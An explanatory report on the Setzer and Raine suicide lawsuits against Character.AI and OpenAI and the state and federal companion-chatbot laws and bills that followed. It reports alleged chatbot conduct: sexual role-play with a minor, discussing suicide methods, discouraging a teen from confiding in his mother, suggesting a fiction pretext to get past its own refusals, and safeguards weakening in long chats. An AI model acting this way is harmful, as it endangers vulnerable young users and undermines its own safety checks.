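# How chatbot harms to teenagers moved lawmakers on companion AI

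## The lawsuits over the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine (2024 to 2026)

A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses like a person and can keep up a relationship with a user over many sessions. In 2024 and 2025, two American families sued the makers of such systems after their teenage sons died by suicide. Both families then pressed for legislation, and by the end of 2026 California, other states, the Federal Trade Commission and Congress had all considered how these products should treat children. Much of the later debate used facts and vocabulary from the lawsuits.

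The two boys used different kinds of product. Character.AI, an app that the California company Character Technologies opened to the public in 2022, offers characters made by its users. A user writes a name, a description and a greeting, and a language model (a program that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) replies as that character to anyone who opens the chat. ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is a general assistant with one default manner, and most people use it for answers or help with writing. The difference is smaller in practice, because ChatGPT can carry details from one conversation to the next, and a teenager who talks to it every night about his troubles has something close to a companion.

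The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 and found that 64% used chatbots, but only 12% had gone to one for emotional support or advice. ChatGPT was used by 59% and Character.AI by 9%. In spring 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's media group, surveyed 1,060 teenagers and found much higher use of AI companions, with 72% having tried one and 52% using one at least a few times a month. Definitions probably explain most of the gap, since Common Sense asked about any AI that served as a digital friend or character, including general assistants used that way. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), OpenAI says teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. An average that low can hide a small group of very heavy users, and the parents in both cases describe their sons as heavy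 users.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, of Orlando, Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023, soon after his fourteenth birthday. He died in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, found long conversations on his phone, many of them with a character modeled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. She filed a wrongful-death suit in federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her lawyers later called it the country's first wrongful-death suit against an AI company, in a petition filed with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

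Garcia alleged that the character professed love for her son, had sexual conversations with him and stayed in role after he wrote about killing himself. She said that over those ten months he withdrew from his family, did worse at school and gave up basketball. Character Technologies said it cared deeply about its users' safety. It also said Sewell himself had edited some of the character's replies to make them more explicit, which the app allowed.

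Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) lists claims including product liability, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Product liability makes a manufacturer legally responsible for harm caused by a defective design or a missing warning.

Garcia also sued Google because the app's technology and founders came from there. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had worked on conversational language models at Google before leaving to start Character Technologies. In August 2024, two months before the suit, Google hired both men back and licensed the company's technology in a deal that news outlets valued at about $2.7 billion. Garcia argued that Google had supplied people, money and know-how to a product it knew was risky. Google answered that the two companies were entirely separate and that it had never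 designed or managed the app.

Character Technologies moved to dismiss the case on January 24, 2025, in a filing that Garcia (2025) later attached to her Senate testimony. Its main defense was the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts had dismissed earlier suits that blamed a death on a song, a film or a video game, because holding publishers liable for harmful words restricts what the public may hear. The company argued that a chatbot's words deserve the same protection. It also argued that "product liability law does not apply to a service like C.AI", as quoted in slides from George Mason University (2026).

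On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She found that Character Technologies could invoke its users' right to receive speech, even where the company claimed no speech of its own. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", as the Free Speech Center reported, because the defendants had compared the app to games and films without explaining how it resembled them in the respects that matter. In the words that Legal Newsline quotes, they failed to explain "why words strung together by" a language model are speech. No person at Character Technologies chose the sentences that Sewell read, as a novelist or game designer would, and Conway wanted the defendants to explain why those sentences should be protected anyway.

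Free-speech lawyers disliked the ruling. FIRE, a civil liberties group, complains on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that the judge gave the constitutional question only a cursory look. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, reads the qualifier "at this stage" as a sign that the court was uneasy with a new legal question. That reading seems fair, since Conway declined to end the case early on the company's constitutional theory but left room for the company to prove it later. She dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, but Futurism noted that the product claims survived against Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

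Meanwhile, the company had been changing its product. When Garcia sued, it announced a pop-up directing users who mention self-harm to the US national suicide prevention line (988, by phone or text), along with reminders that the characters are not real people. It later added a separate model for teenagers and reports for parents. On October 29, 2025, it said it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25, with a two-hour daily limit until then. It also said it would introduce age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or checking whether a user is a minor. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with characters. The company mentioned press reports and questions from regulators when it explained the decision, so the lawsuit was not the only cause.

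In January 2026 Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families who had brought similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. The parties did not disclose the terms. No jury heard the evidence, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Other courts may follow the opinion, but a trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, searched his devices and found his conversations with ChatGPT. On August 26, 2025, they filed *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) in San Francisco Superior Court against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the firms that represented Garcia, also represents the Raines.

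The Raines bring seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, one over the design and one over the lack of warnings. Strict liability requires proof that a defect caused harm, but not that the defendant was careless. Two negligence claims also concern the design and the lack of warnings, but they require proof of carelessness. The other three are a claim under California's unfair competition law, a wrongful-death claim, and a survival action, which seeks damages for what Adam suffered before he died.

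Adam Raine's parents allege that over a period of months ChatGPT went from helping their son with homework to being his closest confidant. They say it discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help him write a farewell letter. Their case relies heavily on counts, including those from OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content. They say the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, and that flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April. They also say that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, and that its memory feature had stored his age.

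The Raines count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, but the second figure alone does not separate encouragement from warning, because a reply that urges someone to call a crisis line may also mention suicide. The stronger evidence against OpenAI is the allegation that its own software flagged the danger with high confidence 23 times and no conversation ended. But the Raines also allege that the last photograph Adam sent scored zero for self-harm risk, which suggests that the software was much less accurate than the 99.8% they attribute to it.

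The Raines also allege in their complaint that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing on GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week so that it could launch a day before a Google event. They cite figures that OpenAI published in August 2025 with its next major model, GPT-5. GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when testers asked a single harmful question, but 73.5% when they used conversations of several turns. The lower score is more relevant to Adam's case because his conversations ran to hundreds of messages a day. On the day of the filing, OpenAI acknowledged in a post that its safeguards can weaken over long exchanges and promised improvements, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

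In October 2025, the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules on suicide twice before Adam's death. Under the older rules, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse conversations about suicide. According to the complaint, OpenAI instructed the model in May 2024 to stay in these conversations, and in February 2025 it took suicide off the list of forbidden subjects and told the model to take care instead. The amendment changed the accusation from recklessness to intentional misconduct, which would make it easier to win punitive damages. Many clinicians would hesitate to cut off a person in distress, and the complaint does not rule out that OpenAI changed its rules for the same reason.

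OpenAI answered the lawsuit in November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. It said the full chats showed that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. It also said he had broken the terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had designed it to work.

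The two accounts overlap more than the tone of the filings suggests. The Raines state in their own complaint that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested getting help, and they quote Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since about the age of 11. The parties disagree about what followed these referrals. The family says that the conversation continued, and that when ChatGPT did refuse, Adam could get past the refusal by claiming to be writing fiction. OpenAI treats this workaround as a breach of its rules by the user, while the family considers it a design fault and alleges that ChatGPT suggested the excuse itself.

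OpenAI changed ChatGPT while the case was pending. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let a parent link accounts, set quiet hours and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. It also began to route sensitive conversations to models that reason longer before answering, and in January 2026 it started estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to likely minors. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. In August 2026 it released a version called ChatGPT for Teens, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

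The Raines' suit has moved slowly. On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge joined it with eleven others in a single coordinated proceeding, a step OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order also paused the cases until a judge could take charge of all of them, which made OpenAI's separate request for a pause unnecessary. Judge Ethan Schulman now presides, and at the start of December 2026 the Raines' claims were still undecided.

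### The chatbot as a defective product

Lawyers for both families sued over how the companies built the chatbots rather than what the chatbots wrote, and that choice got Garcia's suit past a motion to dismiss. A claim about a chatbot's words faces a First Amendment defense. It may also face one under Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for what other people post. OpenAI invoked Section 230 in its answer to the Raines. A claim about a missing age check or cut-off is more like a product-defect claim, such as one over a car without a brake.

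Conway accepted the distinction for the purposes of her ruling. She wrote that courts do not generally count ideas or expressions as products, but she treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages. The Raines use California's two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and the second if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Showing that a safer design was available to the maker helps a plaintiff under the second test. The Raines point out that ChatGPT firmly refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and songs, so OpenAI evidently knew how to build a firm refusal.

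The theory is vulnerable because a language model's design reaches the user only through the words it produces, so a court may find it hard to separate design from expression. Age checks and parental alerts are clearly design, but an agreeable manner, which both families put near the center of their cases, is much harder to classify. The companies also deny that their chatbots are products. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims could fail, leaving the families to prove negligence.

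No court has yet decided whether a chatbot caused either death. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would justify a legal remedy. Conway ruled only on that question in the Setzer case, which then settled. In *Raine*, the family must show that ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor in Adam's death, while OpenAI can argue that his illness came first and that he might have died even without ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a group that size, some people will die whatever the software does, and others could die because of it, so these figures can't show what caused Adam's death. A jury would have to rely on the transcripts, his medical history and expert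 testimony.

### The suits that followed

The coordinated California proceeding had grown from twelve cases to 33 by December 2026. Many of the plaintiffs are relatives of adults who died, or living users who say that ChatGPT fed their delusions, rather than parents of teenagers. One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED that conversations with ChatGPT had persuaded the boy that a character like his was bound to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026). The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) filed the suit in October. Unlike Adam Raine, Mathias died after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and age estimation, so his case may test whether those changes were adequate.

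States have also sued OpenAI. According to Rinkerman (2026), Florida was the first, suing both the company and Altman in June 2026, and its attorney general also opened a criminal investigation of the company. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits with shared lawyers and long identical passages. All but Arizona's attorney general are Republicans. Their main allegation, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI told the public its product was safe when it was not. They also allege that it collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI replied that it already has protections for young users and wants rules that cover the whole industry, "not just one company".

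The states can usually avoid the hardest part of the families' cases, which is proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. A state that sues for deception under its consumer protection law has to show that the company misled people. The states also ask for more than a grieving family could, seeking penalties and changes to how ChatGPT works. Some of them make a further demand that has little to do with teenagers. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they want limits on the development of self-improving AI models until OpenAI can show that such models are aligned with human values.

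## California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 (January to October 2025)

California state senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from San Diego, introduced Senate Bill 243 on companion chatbots on January 30, 2025, three months after Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies. He cited Sewell Setzer's death as a reason for the bill. Amendments made nine days after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI removed several of the bill's strictest requirements. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on October 13.

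### Setzer's death and the case for the bill

The January version dealt with chatbots used by minors, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing obligations for chatbots used by minors (SB 243)*. Operators, the companies that offer chatbots to the public, would have had to take reasonable steps to stop the chatbots from encouraging excessive use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do to hold players' attention. Operators would also have had to remind users regularly that the chatbot was artificial. Common Sense Media (2025) endorsed the bill within days.

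By its first committee hearing, on April 8, the bill covered users of all ages. In a statement for that hearing, included in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), Padilla wrote that when a Florida teenager ended his life after growing attached to a chatbot, "it became evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children". Committee staff described Setzer's case at length, along with that of a 17-year-old in Texas whose family blamed chatbots for his self-harm, and wrote that such incidents made action more urgent. The committee approved the bill 12–0.

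Garcia held a press conference with Senator Steve Padilla and testified at several hearings in support of the bill, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*.

The bill's opponents in April were three business groups and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. The foundation argued that a ban on encouraging engagement restricts speech, so the state would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. It doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify limiting what adults could use. The Senate passed the bill 28–5 on June 3, twelve weeks before the Raines filed their suit.

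In July, a coalition led by TechNet, a technology trade group, complained to the Assembly that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot included general assistants such as ChatGPT. In *Companion chatbots* (2025), staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the broad definition, noting that people also form intense attachments to general assistants. Their examples included a woman who had fallen in love with ChatGPT.

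The Raine suit gave Padilla a much stronger example. On August 27, the day after the filing, he wrote to every member of the legislature (Office of Senator Steve Padilla, 2025). He retold the parents' allegations, quoted OpenAI's admission that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations, and named Setzer and Garcia. He specifically asked that the bill keep covering general-purpose models like ChatGPT, and the final text does. He also listed "preventing addictive engagement patterns" among the bill's safeguards, but that safeguard was no longer in the bill eight days later.

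### The September amendments

The Assembly amended the bill on September 4. The version its committees considered in July was close to the one the Senate committee considered in April, so the table below compares the July version with the final law.

| Subject | July 2025 text | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use | No duty |
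| Notice that the chatbot is AI | Every user, at the start of each interaction | Known minors; other users only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human |
| Reminder every three hours | Every user | Known minors only, with a suggestion to take a break |
| Sexual content | No duty | Reasonable measures to protect known minors |
| Independent audits | Regular audits, with a public summary | No duty |
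| Annual report to the state | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often a chatbot raised the subject | How often the operator referred users to crisis services, and its protocols, from July 2027 |
| Exemptions | Customer service bots | Also some business tools, video game characters and smart speakers |
| Right to sue | Anyone injured by a violation | Unchanged |

Many of these changes match objections the TechNet coalition made in July. The coalition called the reminders unnecessary for general assistants and the audits costly, and warned that duties toward minors would force companies to verify everyone's age. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, reported that industry groups had won significant concessions. He also reported, citing two people briefed on the talks, that Newsom's office was consulted on the amendments.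 Padilla confirmed he had worked closely with the governor's office.

The change to the annual reports also had a legal motive. In 2024, a federal appeals court had blocked a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025) warned that a duty to count users' suicidal remarks might fail for similar reasons, and noted that Padilla was willing to refine it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had also raised a First Amendment objection to the ban on encouraging engagement. Lobbying was probably not the only reason for the cuts, but it explains more of them than the constitutional concerns do, since nobody had argued that audits violated free speech.

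Several child-safety groups stopped supporting the bill. On September 7, Haworth (2025), in *SB 243*, withdrew the support of Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies. She objected to the weaker protections, new exemptions, loss of audits and long wait for reports. She especially criticized limiting duties to users whom operators know to be minors, since operators can easily avoid knowing. Common Sense Media, the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, and Mothers Against Media Addiction also withdrew their support. The pediatricians feared that parents would think their children were protected when they were not.

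Padilla told Lima-Strong that he too wanted the strongest possible protections, but that a bill protects nobody unless the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. Some supporters, including the state's psychiatric association, continued to back SB 243. Two trade groups that had opposed it, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress, came to prefer it to a stricter bill, AB 1064.

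The Assembly passed SB 243 by 59–1 on September 10, and the Senate agreed to the amendments the next day by 33–3, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*. Opposition in the Senate had fallen from five votes in June to three. Either the Raine suit or the milder text could explain the drop, but the vote count doesn't show which one did.

### What the law requires

SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, a company cannot escape the law by marketing its chatbot as a homework helper. A video game character is exempt only if its replies are limited to the game and it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually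 explicit conduct. A smart speaker is exempt only if it neither sustains a relationship nor tends to provoke an emotional response.

Before anyone uses a companion chatbot, SB 243 requires its operator to have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, publish the details online, and warn users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them that they are talking to an AI.

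Under SB 243, when a teenage user mentions self-harm to a companion chatbot, the operator must show her a notice referring her to a crisis service, such as a hotline. After three hours of conversation, it must remind her to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling her to engage in sexually explicit conduct. The operator must include the referral in its yearly count for the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, without identifying her. It does not have to end the conversation or alert her parents.

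SB 243 does not require the operator to find out her age. If the operator does not know it, it must still have the protocol and refer her to a crisis service, but it does not have to give her the three-hour reminder or apply the sexual-content measures. It has to disclose that the chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would be misled, a test that advocates told Axios invites disputes (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025).

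The law also leaves unclear when a company knows that a user is a minor, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) points out. For example, a teenager might mention her age in a chat without ever entering a birthday. A separate California law will require app stores to send developers signals about users' ages. ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI 'Companion Chatbot' Regulation* (2025) predicts that these signals will be one of the main ways to determine when the duties toward minors apply.

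The law also gives injured people a private right of action, so they can sue without waiting for the state to act. The girl would need an "injury in fact", meaning a concrete harm. According to the Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff, a missing reminder would not be enough by itself, but she might have a claim if the operator failed to refer her to a crisis service and she then suffered a mental health episode. She could seek a court order, attorney's fees and the greater of her actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The staff expected actual damages to exceed $1,000 in almost every case. SB 243 leaves other legal claims intact, so her family could also bring a product liability suit.

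Garcia said after the signing that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide. The law is weaker than that, because it requires a protocol for preventing such content but sets no standard for how well the protocol must work. The crisis notice might have made little difference in Raine's case, since ChatGPT had already suggested many times that he get help. The sexual-content rule covers images and directly urging sexual conduct, but apparently not written erotic role-play, which is closer to what Garcia alleged.

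New York enacted a companion chatbot law in May 2025 as part of its state budget, before California enacted SB 243, although Padilla's office called SB 243 the first law of its kind in the nation. New York's law requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and remind every user, not only known minors, that the chatbot is AI. California's law was the first with special protections for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

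### AB 1064 and the veto

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, wrote the stricter bill, AB 1064, and Common Sense Media sponsored it. Her original version also included risk ratings for children's AI products and limits on facial recognition, but the Senate narrowed it to companion chatbots. The final version prohibited companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior.

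The forbidden behavior listed in the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) included encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, engaging in sexual interactions, and putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy or safety. SB 243 regulates companies' procedures, whereas AB 1064 would have kept chatbots that could foreseeably cause these harms away from minors. From 2027, an operator would have had to treat the 15-year-old as a child unless it had reasonably determined that she was an adult.

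Supporters of AB 1064 used the two deaths more directly than Padilla had. In a joint letter, Common Sense Media and its allies described both lawsuits and named Adam and Sewell. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that the outcry over such cases had helped the bill through the legislature. The Assembly first passed it 59–12, the Senate passed it 31–6, and the Assembly approved the final text 60–8. Three Assembly members who had initially voted no voted yes on the final text, after the Senate had narrowed the bill and the Raines had sued.

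On September 19, industry groups asked Newsom to veto AB 1064 in CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025). They argued that almost any chatbot could meet the bill's definition, which included asking unprompted questions about emotions. They said a chatbot that checked whether a user needed anything might qualify. They also argued that the bill would violate older teenagers' right to receive information. In an earlier letter, opponents asked how a chatbot required to put factual accuracy ahead of a child's wishes should answer a child who asks whether a sick parent will die.

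The groups' economic argument was much weaker. They estimated that California could lose $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in tax revenue, but this assumed the state would miss most of the growth expected from AI. A law about what companies may offer to minors would not plausibly cause that.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 within hours of signing SB 243, according to Newsday (2025). He called the interactions it targeted "abhorrent" but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely and cannot do so if the law keeps it from them. He promised to work on another bill the following year, and that work led to Adam's Law in 2026.

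His concern had some basis. No developer can test every reply a language model might produce, so a cautious company might have shut minors out rather than defend a claim that harmful replies were not foreseeable. Bauer-Kahan answered that educational tools and other safe uses would have remained legal. The outcome would have depended on how courts read "foreseeably capable", but companies would have had to decide whether to admit teenagers before any court had ruled.

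Advocates blamed lobbying. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) describes a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Lima-Strong found less spending in public records, though figures for the busiest months were not yet public. TechNet and the Chamber of Progress had each reported nearly $200,000 in California lobbying across all bills for the first half of 2025. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and investors, had spent more than $50,000 in three months on digital ads about California politics, more than two dozen of which attacked AB 1064. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) notes that Newsom's reasons echoed the industry's. He may have already shared the industry's concern, so the similarity doesn't prove that lobbying changed his mind.

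SB 243 passed the Senate in June, before the Raine suit was filed, so the suit cannot explain why the bill was introduced or why it passed that chamber. Setzer's death is a more plausible explanation, given Padilla's statements and Garcia's testimony, although New York passed a similar law with far less attention. By September, legislators knew about both deaths, and large majorities voted for both bills. Newsom signed SB 243, which his office had helped shape and part of the industry had come to accept. The deaths helped put companion chatbots on the legislature's agenda, but they did not overcome Newsom's objections to the stricter bill.

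## The FTC orders, the Senate hearing and the bills in Congress (September 2025 to December 2026)

A leaked document set off the federal response of late 2025. On August 14, 2025, the Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz described Meta's internal rulebook of more than 200 pages on what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved them. Meta confirmed that the document was real, called the passages on romantic conversations with children errors that contradicted its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

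Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, opened an investigation the next day. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, said that Section 230 should not shield companies from liability for their chatbots. On August 25, 44 attorneys general warned Meta, OpenAI and other AI companies that they would answer for it if they knowingly harmed children.

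Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI a day later, so their lawsuit cannot explain any of these reactions. Megan Garcia's suit was ten months old by then and may have made them more likely. Reuters also published a story on August 14 about a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man who died after falling on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had claimed to be a real woman. But Meta's rules for how its chatbots could interact with children drew most of the anger. They were simpler evidence than a death because Meta had written them down and nobody had to prove causation.

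### The FTC's orders

On September 11, 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent 6(b) orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer written questions and supply information about their business. If a company refuses, the FTC can go to court. The FTC uses these orders to study an industry and does not need to suspect anyone of breaking the law, but it can use what it learns in a later investigation.

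The FTC asked the companies how they make money from users' engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked how they enforce age limits, what they tell parents, and what they do with personal information from conversations. Outsiders usually learn these things only when a lawsuit forces companies to disclose them, and Garcia's case settled before trial.

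All three commissioners voted for the study. Commissioner Mark Meador wrote that chatbots are "products like any other", as the families argue in court, and that their makers must obey consumer protection law. Chairman Andrew Ferguson said the FTC also wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI.

By the start of December 2026, almost 15 months later, the FTC had not announced a report or an enforcement case from the study. That is not unusually slow for the agency, which took about a year to report on partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies and nearly four years to report on social media and video services.

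The FTC has since opened a separate inquiry into the risks of the most advanced AI models, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency issued subpoenas in that inquiry in October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry does not concern companionship, so the subpoenas are not a result of the 2025 orders.

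### The parents before the Senate

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 16, 2025, three weeks after the Raines sued. Three parents testified, followed by two experts.

Matthew Raine repeated the main allegations of his complaint and said ChatGPT had become a "suicide coach". He asked OpenAI to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model Adam had used. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT five months later, but by then the company had newer models to offer.

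Garcia told the senators that chatbots had sexually groomed her son, and that Character Technologies had kept her from seeing some of his last messages by calling them trade secrets. She wanted Congress to stop companies from releasing products to children without adequate safeguards.

The third parent, a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe, has a son who survived. She said her son, who is autistic, became paranoid, stopped eating properly and harmed himself after months on Character.AI, and that he was living in a residential treatment center. She also said a chatbot had suggested that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. When she sued, the company tried to move the case into private arbitration under terms her son had accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. She asked for safety testing before release and for families to keep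 their right to go to court.

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, the children's media group, described tests in which its staff used chatbots through accounts registered to teenagers. The chatbots engaged in sexual role-play and gave harmful responses about self-harm and eating disorders. Lab demonstrations like these show that a system can behave dangerously without anyone having been hurt. Unlike the parents' stories, they answered the objection that each death was a rare case involving an already troubled child. They do not show how often real teenagers get such responses, or what happens to them afterward.

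Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association explained why adolescents might be more vulnerable than adults. The brain becomes highly sensitive to social approval around puberty, but self-control matures years later, so teenagers may find it especially hard to stop using a chatbot that always agrees with them. Prinstein also worried that they would miss out on the disagreements that help people learn to handle relationships. Most of this evidence came from research on adolescent development and social media, because there were almost no long-term studies of teenagers and chatbots in 2025.

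Senators of both parties accepted the parents' accounts and used them to support measures they already favored. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, pressed for the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which she and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had first introduced in 2022 to address social media. Blumenthal compared a harmful chatbot to a car with defective brakes. Hawley and the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Dick Durbin of Illinois, wanted families to be able to sue, and on September 29 they introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defects. The act would settle a question that the judge in *Raine* may otherwise have to decide.

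### The GUARD Act

No bill on companion chatbots had become federal law by the start of December 2026. Among those dealing only with chatbots, none had advanced further than the GUARD Act, which Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on October 28, 2025, six weeks after the hearing. The next day, Character Technologies announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors.

The GUARD Act would prohibit anyone under 18 from using an "AI companion". The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026), but the full Senate has not passed it. The version in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026) lists 13 Democratic and seven Republican sponsors, including the Democrat Chris Murphy and the conservative Republican Tom Cotton.

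The original bill would have required operators to verify the age of every user of a general chatbot, but the committee limited this requirement to AI companions. Operators would have to freeze existing companion accounts on the day the law took effect and reopen each one only after confirming that its owner was an adult. A typed birthday would not be enough. Operators could rely on a government ID, a bank or credit card account, or age information from a phone's operating system or app store.

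The ban's reach therefore depends largely on its definition of a companion. A chatbot qualifies if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and also does at least one of three things: show lasting affection, engage with a user's emotional disclosures, or present a persistent persona as a fictional character, sentient being or social entity. Character.AI clearly meets this definition, so Sewell Setzer, at 14, could not lawfully have had an account for talking to its characters. ChatGPT is harder to classify. Adam Raine's conversations were full of emotional disclosures, but OpenAI could argue that an assistant does not simulate a relationship merely by responding to them. If it won that argument, the ban would not have affected Adam's access to ChatGPT.

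Other parts of the bill apply to all chatbots, which would have to disclose at the start of every conversation that they are not human and could not pose as therapists or other licensed professionals. The committee dropped a requirement to repeat this reminder every 30 minutes. The bill would also make it a crime to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or that it solicits, induces or coerces them to kill or injure themselves. The committee raised the maximum fine from $100,000 to $250,000 per offense but limited the suicide provision, which had originally protected users of any age, to minors.

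On minors' access, the GUARD Act is stricter than either California bill of 2025. It would bar minors from all companion chatbots, while SB 243 and the vetoed AB 1064 both let minors use at least some. But families could not sue under the GUARD Act, which leaves enforcement to the federal and state attorneys general.

### Parental controls and the House package

Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced the CHATBOT Act with John Curtis of Utah and Adam Schiff of California on April 28, 2026 (U.S. Senate, *S. 4407*, 2026). The bill would let minors use chatbots under their parents' supervision. Children under 13 would need a "family account" run by a parent, according to the Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Schatz, Cruz Introduce New Bill To Protect Kids On AI Chatbot Platforms*. Teenagers could choose whether to join one, but the accounts of those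 who didn't would stay locked at the most protective settings.

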